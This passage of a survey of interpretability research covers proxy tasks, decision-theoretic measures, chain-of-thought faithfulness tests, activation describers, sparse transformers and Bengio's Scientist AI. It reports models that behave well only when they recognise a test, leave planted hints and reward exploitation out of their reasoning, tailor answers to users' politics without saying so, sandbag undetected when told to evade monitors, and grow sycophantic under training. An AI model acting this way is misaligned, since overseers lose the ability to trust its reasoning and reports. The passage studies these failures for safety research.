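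Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues point out that in such experiments, changing the activations may itself cause some of the bad behaviour.

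The team's own work on sparse autoencoders is better evidence for proxy tasks. For much of 2024, its researchers tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be or how much reducing it would help. They learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. The team then gave the method less priority, although it had proved useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

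A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But a method can succeed on a proxy and still fail at the real aim. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly reason about lying. It would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss models that lie without openly reasoning about it.

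In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard. They call research on a model actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They judge this by concreteness, which is how exactly the research specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works. A method for correcting a stored fact by editing particular weights, with tests of the result, scores high on both, while a statement such as "This could inform safety research" scores low.

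They don't expect all research to score high, and they say exploratory work is essential. But their scales allow generous scoring. They place the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues in the high group on both scales, although it had no comparison group.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use "actionable" differently, to describe a definition of interpretability that people can test and build to. They require that a user be able to predict the model's outputs, but argue that this is not enough. Checking every 10 × 10 black-and-white image would take 2¹⁰⁰ predictions, but only 32 if five yes-or-no concepts carried all the relevant information. The concepts must also mean the same to the model and the user, and the model must have a form the user can reason about. A model could meet all these requirements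 without helping anyone make a better decision.

### Measuring usefulness with decision theory

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that both the DeepMind team and Orgad and colleagues leave "concrete task" too vague. She asks researchers to specify the possible states of the world, the actions available, the evidence the decision-maker sees, and how each action scores in each state. Researchers also need the true probabilities that connect the evidence to the states.

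In a hypothetical example, an auditor has to decide which models were trained on toxic text, and 30% of them were. An auditor who never flags a model is right 70% of the time. If an ideal reasoner who made perfect use of the evidence would be right 95% of the time, the evidence is worth at most 25 percentage points. An explanation that raises real auditors' accuracy from 75% to 85% delivers 10 of those points. If the ideal reasoner could reach only 72%, the task would be useless for comparing explanations, because even the best one could add at most 2 points to the 70% baseline.

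This is better than asking whether an explanation "helped". It also helps identify experiments that make the common mistake of telling participants to aim for one thing and then grading them on another. Researchers can also ask auditors how likely they think it is that a model is toxic, which separates people who misread an explanation from people who read it correctly and then chose badly.

Hullman also claims that changing the type of explanation doesn't change the ceiling. She argues that an explanation is computed from the model, so it can only help people extract information that was already there. This holds if the ideal reasoner already has everything the explanation was computed from, which doesn't seem to be the case in her own example of toxic training data. Two models can give the same harmless reply while their activations differ. Even an ideal reasoner who saw only the reply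 could not tell them apart, but a list of active features might make that possible. If the reasoner also has the weights, the ceiling is fixed, but it then describes what someone with unlimited computing power could achieve and is a poor guide to what people could.

The measure also requires someone to specify a decision in advance. Hullman accepts that this choice is subjective and suggests studying whole classes of decisions, but an insight may matter for a decision nobody has thought of yet.

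### The case for complete understanding

The main complaint against judging research by its uses is that they are hard to predict. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Another replies that most progress in the world comes from small improvements. Both commenters could be right, since theories like Newton's may be rarer than small improvements but more valuable.

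*Returning to ARC* by Christiano argues that without knowing why a network works, nobody can know which changes in its inputs will make it stop working. A proxy task is a kind of sampling, because researchers who succeed on today's models have to assume that future models will resemble them. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and wants a different method ready in case they do.

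Nanda and colleagues describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and list reasons for thinking it remote, including superposition and the ability of networks to compensate when someone disables a part. They would judge it, like other approaches, by results on tasks. That standard is hard to meet for a project whose benefits are expected only near the end, but its supporters need some sign of progress along the way. ARC uses a comparison with sampling, and so far can show progress by that measure mainly for random networks. The case for complete understanding justifies funding some of this research, but not abandoning partial explanations that already work.

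### Different questions

Some of this disagreement disappears if researchers are asking different questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, from ICML 2026, sorts explanations by the level of organisation they describe, the kind of analysis they use, the period they cover, and how widely they generalise. It applies this scheme to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and to grokking, where a network memorises its training data and much later begins to handle new cases.

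Modular addition, the task of adding on a clock, is a standard example of grokking. Explaining how the finished network adds requires an account of the circles and angles it uses. Explaining why it took so long to stop memorising requires a history of its training. Predicting whether other networks will do the same requires a principle that covers many of them. An explanation that fully answers one of these questions may not answer the others, so it makes little sense to fault an account of a circuit for not explaining training. But sorting explanations by form doesn't settle conflicts between explanations of the same form. If two explanations propose different algorithms for the same XOR network, they answer the same question, and at most one describes what the network does.

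### One explanation, several verdicts

Suppose a bank's network flags suspicious payments using twenty yes-or-no fields. A researcher explains the network with the rule that it flags a payment if at least two of three warning signs are present (a new account, a foreign address and a large amount). The network actually adds 1 to a score for each warning sign, moves the score up or down by 0.05 for each of the other seventeen fields, and flags the payment if the score is above 1.5. If all combinations of fields are equally likely, the rule agrees with the network 99.5% of the time.

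The rule is short and testable, and replacing a warning sign with another field would ruin it. Whether it is also better than a longer explanation that includes the seventeen small effects depends on the amount of data. On 1,000 payments, the rule loses about 44 bits of accuracy through its few mistakes. If describing the small effects takes another 100 bits, the short rule is better by the numerical form of Deutsch's criterion. On 10,000 payments, the rule loses about 440 bits, so the longer explanation is better, although the network is the same.

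A worst-case proof built on the rule can guarantee agreement on only a quarter of the combinations. The seventeen fields can move the score by up to 17 × 0.05 = 0.85. That is too little to change the result when none or all of the warning signs are present, because the score is then 1.5 away from the threshold. It is enough to change it when one or two signs are present, because the score is then only 0.5 away.

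A heuristic estimate that treats the fields as independent does much better. Their combined effect is typically about 0.05 × √17, or 0.21, and seldom reaches 0.5, so the estimated agreement is 99.4%, very close to the true figure. If the fields are correlated in real payments, someone has to point that out and the estimate has to change.

The rule is an excellent explanation for a customer with two warning signs who wants to know why the bank blocked her payment. She can learn from it that the payment would almost certainly have gone through from a domestic address. It doesn't explain why the network learned to rely on these three signs, so the bank's engineers would have to look for the reason in the training data. It could also seriously mislead the bank's security officer, because it implies that the network will catch any thief whose payment shows two warning signs. In fact, such a thief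 will get through every time if he can set fourteen of the other seventeen fields to lower the score.

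## Explanations that models give in words

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, which takes much less work than finding a circuit or writing a proof. The reply is usually fluent and often plausible, but it may not accurately describe how the model produced the answer. To check this, researchers have to compare the reply with other evidence about the model.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

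In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The researchers could check this reply because they had traced the computation. They had trained transcoders with 30 million features on the model and used them to map which features influenced which. The map for 36 + 59 shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other computes only the last digit, exactly: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give 95. Neither path carries a 1. The researchers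 found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where Claude described its method.

Experiments on the model itself support the last-digit path. The "6 + 9" feature is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model gave the year as 1998 instead of 1995.

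Claude's reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, and a child could learn to add from it, but it is wrong about how Claude got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process, and nothing in the training made its explanations match its method.

This is one example from a small, old model, and the researchers say their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example doesn't show that models are always wrong about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can describe some of the complex processes behind their decisions. Claude also had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write down a 1 and carry it. A model that writes out its steps before answering might use them.

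### Hints that change the answer

Before answering, reasoning models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. If this text mentioned everything that influenced the answer, people could oversee a model by reading it. To test whether it does, researchers usually plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it.

Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to that option, they count the answer as influenced. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

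In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

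Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a similar test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint also made a large difference:

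| What the hint offers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged cheating more often than deferring to someone. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a related pattern in DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

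We can't conclude from these numbers that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

The score also depends on how the texts are judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its texts, but 98.9% when a keyword search came first and a panel of models judged only the remaining texts. A keyword search would accept "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself", even if the model then chose C because of the professor.

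Young also found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to list their influences, and a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the final answer.

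Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might give a well-argued "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. A general tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not entirely.

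### Preferences that arrive in an email

AI agents read emails, documents and search results as well as the user's messages, and any of these can influence an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source makes a difference. One question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a cue about the user's politics, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The cue either states the preference outright or leaves the model to infer it from something like the user's browsing history.

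They use a stricter standard than a mention of the cue, requiring the chain of thought to state an intention to tailor the answer. Their main measure is

unrecorded rate = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and R is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and 20 of those 50 record it. Then F is 0.5, R is 0.4 and the unrecorded rate is 0.3. Using R alone could make a model look worse than it is, because a model that rarely follows preferences has few decisions to record.

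All 15 models tested, which had between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in R ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The unrecorded rate was also 3 to 21 points higher for tool cues on every model. Cues that the models had to infer also lowered R on every model, and differences in the cues' clarity did not fully explain this.

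Asking the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed the gap mainly because the models recorded less about cues in user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

Gema and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to pick out the answers that had followed a preference. They measured how often it gave a higher suspicion score to a transcript whose answer had followed a preference than to one whose answer had not, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, and access to the chain of thought added at most 0.019. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore have learned little beyond what was in the answer.

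These rates depend on the judgment of Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge confirmed the main patterns but found more recorded decisions for every model. The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which holds that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs. The findings probably differ because a model can lean toward a user's politics without any written reasoning, while complicated misbehaviour may require planning.

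### Reasoning the answer depends on

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when computing later tokens. The model therefore needs the text to solve a hard enough problem, but it may have given the same answer to an easy one without it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by editing them. Suppose a model multiplies 4,387 by 6,529 and writes four partial products, the last of which is 4,387 × 9 = 39,483. The correct total is 28,642,723. A researcher changes 39,483 to 39,583 and lets the model continue. If the total rises by 100, the model used that line. This is similar to an interchange intervention, but it changes the model's words instead of its activations.

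If the total stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes similar experiments in which conclusions often stayed the same when the reasoning was changed. It also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

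Text that determines a model's answer can still leave out an important influence on it. Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model writes a paragraph arguing for Sydney, never mentions the professor, and answers "Sydney". When a researcher replaces the paragraph with an argument for Canberra, the model answers "Canberra". The answer depends on the text, but the text doesn't explain why the model argued for Sydney. A model can also mention the professor in text that has no effect on its answer. Researchers therefore can't use the hint test to find out whether a model needs its reasoning, or the editing test to find out whether that reasoning is complete.

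The most capable models of 2026 have more control over what they write, which adds a difficulty that the 2025 hint tests did not measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

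The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as one of the best Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning text. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems right, since a model that can control its reasoning text doesn't necessarily use this ability to hide things in normal use. But models do leave relevant things out. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put into words its awareness of being tested.

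### Models trained to describe activations

Researchers can bypass a model's own account by training a second language model to describe the first one's activations. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call such a system an "activation verbaliser". Their example is LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024.

To make a training example, researchers might instruct the first model to talk like a pirate and then give it an ordinary message. They record its activations only on the ordinary message, then write a question ("How will the assistant speak?") and its answer ("Like a pirate"). The describing model receives the question in words and the recorded activations in place of some of its own. Training adjusts its weights until it gives the right answer. After the describing model has trained on many such examples, people can ask it new questions about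 activations from new prompts.

Unlike a probe, a trained describer can answer almost any question in full sentences. But it is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, so it can also add content that isn't in the activations. Training doesn't prevent this. Nobody has an independent list of what the activations represent, so the training answers are based on what the researchers put in the prompt, and the describer can do well by guessing that accurately.

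A medical case from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the problem, although they studied it with their feature maps rather than a trained describer. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The case points to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. If a trained describer had reported that the model was representing preeclampsia, it might have read this from the activations, or it might have read only the symptoms and made the diagnosis itself.

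Lindsey and colleagues tested their own finding by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, so the original model must have used something like the diagnosis. A describer's claims need the same kind of check. Researchers can also give another model the prompt without the activations. If it answers just as well, the describer's success is no evidence that it read anything from the activations beyond what was in the prompt.

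Researchers can also make such checks part of the training. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and researchers replace some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. If the replaced activations carry the link between city and country, the answer should change to "Italy". In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain how such swaps affect their own outputs. A model trained this way has to predict the results of interventions, so it can't succeed just by sounding plausible, but its answers are only as good as the range of swaps that researchers try.

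### Training descriptions and behaviour to agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a more general version of this idea. Standard training scores each of a model's answers separately, so it can't directly penalise two answers for contradicting each other. They would add a score φ for sets of answers, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. In one version, training maximises

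L + λ · (average of φ)

where L is the usual objective, written so that higher is better, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The answers can include the model's descriptions of itself. If a model states that it would refuse request A but not request B, researchers can send it both requests and check. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour so that they match. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that models often describe themselves as helpful and honest on questionnaires and then behave differently.

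They also apply the proposal to the orbit networks of Vafa and colleagues. A model that predicts planets' positions would have to state a rule as well, and would lose a point for each position the rule got wrong.

However, a rule can agree with everything a model does and still be wrong about how the model does it. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 is false, but column addition always gives the right total, so it matches Claude's answer on every sum that Claude gets right. Training for agreement between the stated rule and the answers would give the false account a perfect score. An orbit network that fits ellipses could also get a perfect score by stating Newton's law, because ellipses and Newton's law give the same positions in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues. A score based on swapping activations could catch these errors, because it tests what happens inside the model.

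Pres and colleagues also propose training models to write more faithful chains of thought, by changing the factors that a model calls decisive and checking whether its answer changes as expected. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. Researchers raise the income, and the model approves the loan, so the explanation passes. But the model may also have counted the applicant's neighbourhood against her, so that it would have approved the original application from a different address. The test can't detect this, because it changes only the factors that the model mentioned.

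Training for agreement can also produce useless answers, because a model could learn to describe itself so vaguely that nothing it did would contradict the description. Pres and colleagues warn that models may become overly cautious to avoid contradicting themselves, and suggest combining the consistency score with training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training sometimes made models more inclined to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

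Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee transparency or honesty. If people judge the explanations, training may reward whatever they find persuasive. Strong pressure for consistency might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report an intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations. Broad checks are therefore worthwhile, but they give little protection against a model that can recognise them, because it could match its description during tests and depart from it at other times.

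## Systems designed to be explainable from the start

Most of the methods so far try to explain a finished black box. Some researchers would rather design systems from the start so that people can follow them.

### Rules instead of explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using black boxes to decide matters such as bail, parole or medical treatment when a readable model performs as well. It criticizes the common practice of explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary, and if it matches in only 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong.

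An imitation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record to predict who will be arrested. Both are correlated with race in the US data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. A defendant would then read that the model predicts her arrest because she is black, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

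Rudin's argument doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. An exact account of a large network might be as long as the network itself, in which case replacing the network with it would gain nothing. The map of how Claude added 36 and 59 explains a single answer and was never meant to replace the model. But if a short and exact substitute exists, there seems little reason to keep the black box. Lemos and colleagues, for example, replaced their network with Newton's formula.

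COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Rudin compares it with the following model, which a program called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| If the person is male and aged 18–20 | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, if aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
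| Otherwise | No arrest |

On the Broward County data, the two models had similar rates of both correct and false alarms. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of wrong predictions) + λ · (number of rules)

If λ, the penalty per rule, is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the predictions to improve the list's score. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without evaluating them, and it found the best list in under a minute.

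A 22-year-old man with two prior offences can see that the list predicts his arrest, and that it would not if he had one fewer offence or were two years older. Anyone can also see that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record, and can object to that. Flaws in COMPAS are harder to notice. It does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Typing errors are another risk, since about 73% of forms will contain at least one if each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of an error.

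The list fully explains the model's predictions, but it doesn't show why young men are arrested more often or what would happen if a court sent one of them to a job-training programme.

COMPAS is also a weak test of whether simple rules can replace complicated models. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her better evidence comes from other projects. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models predicted equally well. When her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data.

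Rudin expects such results elsewhere because many different models are usually about equally accurate when data are limited. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple.

### Where short rules fail

Her examples use tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or debts, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing. If a bird moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel on it changes value, so a short list of rules about pixels couldn't recognise the bird.

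Rudin accepts this and proposes a different design for images. A prototype network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the network's calculation, not an imitation of it. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities, so when it matches two heads, a person can't tell whether it relied on their colour, their shape or the leaves behind them.

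Language is harder still, and nobody has found a short list of rules that continues arbitrary text well. The argument from many equally good models is also weaker for language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, and more data rule out more models.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues for readable models only where stakes are high, and treats handwriting recognition, image classification on the internet and online advertising as low-stakes uses. These uses do need less scrutiny, but the type of task doesn't determine the stakes. Reading X-rays is also image classification, and Rudin describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the X-ray machine, not the patient's illness.

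Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, relays the same proposal from the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a model made of a few conditions they can apply in their heads. Such a law would have little effect on language models, because no readable model is as accurate. Rudin's milder proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models perform, so someone would at least have to try to build one.

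### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the language model itself easier to understand. In the sparsest models they trained at OpenAI, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which should reduce superposition.

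The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. At the same overall loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models. Disabling the circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary.

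The circuit that matches a closing quotation mark to its opening mark has only nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where that value determines the closing mark.

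Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (correct) |
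| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the sparse model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the original examples, because the researchers used the explanation to answer what-if questions about inputs outside the original task.

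These successes are on very easy problems. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, which took about a day for each. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions.

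A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

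They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A second test, on the colon that ends some lines of Python, had a smaller effect. As with other alignment maps, a successful change doesn't prove that the dense model normally works the same way. But if the method proves reliable, researchers could train a sparse model to match a dense one only on an important behaviour such as deception, which would take much less computation than matching all of the dense model's behaviour.

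Later work has moved from circuits to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compared sparse and dense models of code and simple stories. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each had a meaning that could be stated on its own, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Sparsity makes models easier to interpret, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

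### Theories and answers

Making a transformer sparse makes its parts easier to read. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI whose hypotheses people can read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but not pursue goals.

One part, the world model, generates theories about causes and effects, written in ordinary or formal language. Each theory gets a weight:

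weight ∝ P(data | theory) · 2^(−length in bits)

A theory's weight increases with the probability it gives the observations, and halves with every extra bit of the theory's length. The logarithm of this weight is accuracy minus complexity, the score Ayonrinde and Jaburi used for Deutsch's criterion. The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

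Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch at a hospital. Theory A is that no other program uses the part of the system that the patch changes, and theory B is that the patient alarms use it. B takes two more bits to state, which divides its weight by four, but it makes the observations twice as probable. The weights are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the chance of harm is 1% under A and 90% under B, the weighted average risk is about 31%, whereas a system that relied only on the best theory would have reported 1%.

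Real questions involve far too many theories to average one by one, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the average. It could be trained on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large network. Similarly, a short theory could be readable even if the network that computes its consequences is not.

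They argue that an AI is dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could output only probabilities, and nothing in its training would reward it for what happens after it answers. The training objective has a single best solution, so a system that reached it could not choose an answer for its effect on people.

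Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence of what someone claimed. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record that a person wrote it and separately estimate whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken.

Bengio and colleagues expect explicit hypotheses to help with oversight because people can challenge them one at a time. A hospital engineer who saw theory B could check whether the alarms use that part of the system, and the answer would be more useful to her than the 31% figure. She could also ask for the evidence behind each step, as a scientist would when reviewing a colleague's work.

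### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components. Two months later, it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

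*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. The paper is theoretical, and it sets requirements for turning raw text into labelled claims and facts but does not give an algorithm for doing so.

In this version, a network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and an Explainer proposes statements that might help with a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor evaluates the statements, and the system averages over several sets of them to get its answer. The explanation therefore contributes to the answer, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1. Training would also penalise a plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent. But the Predictor can also answer without an explanation, and the probability of each step still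 comes from a network that people can't read.

The design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer or blocks an action if the Predictor's estimate of the added risk is too high. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still carry too much risk. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

To define R, the paper groups all possible Predictors by training loss, before any training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

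The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure either. It argues that R should be small because serious harm would require many underestimates of risk that fit together. If a disaster needed 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, all 20 would occur with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if a single fault in the network lowered every estimate of risk, the probability could be close to 10%. ARC's estimate for its catastrophe detector has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues include C to allow for accidental patterns that training might strengthen, so the guarantee is only as strong as the argument that C is small.

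The theorem also measures risk by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contain no sign that the patch affects the alarms, a Predictor can miss the danger and still count as safe.

### Inference, readability and agents

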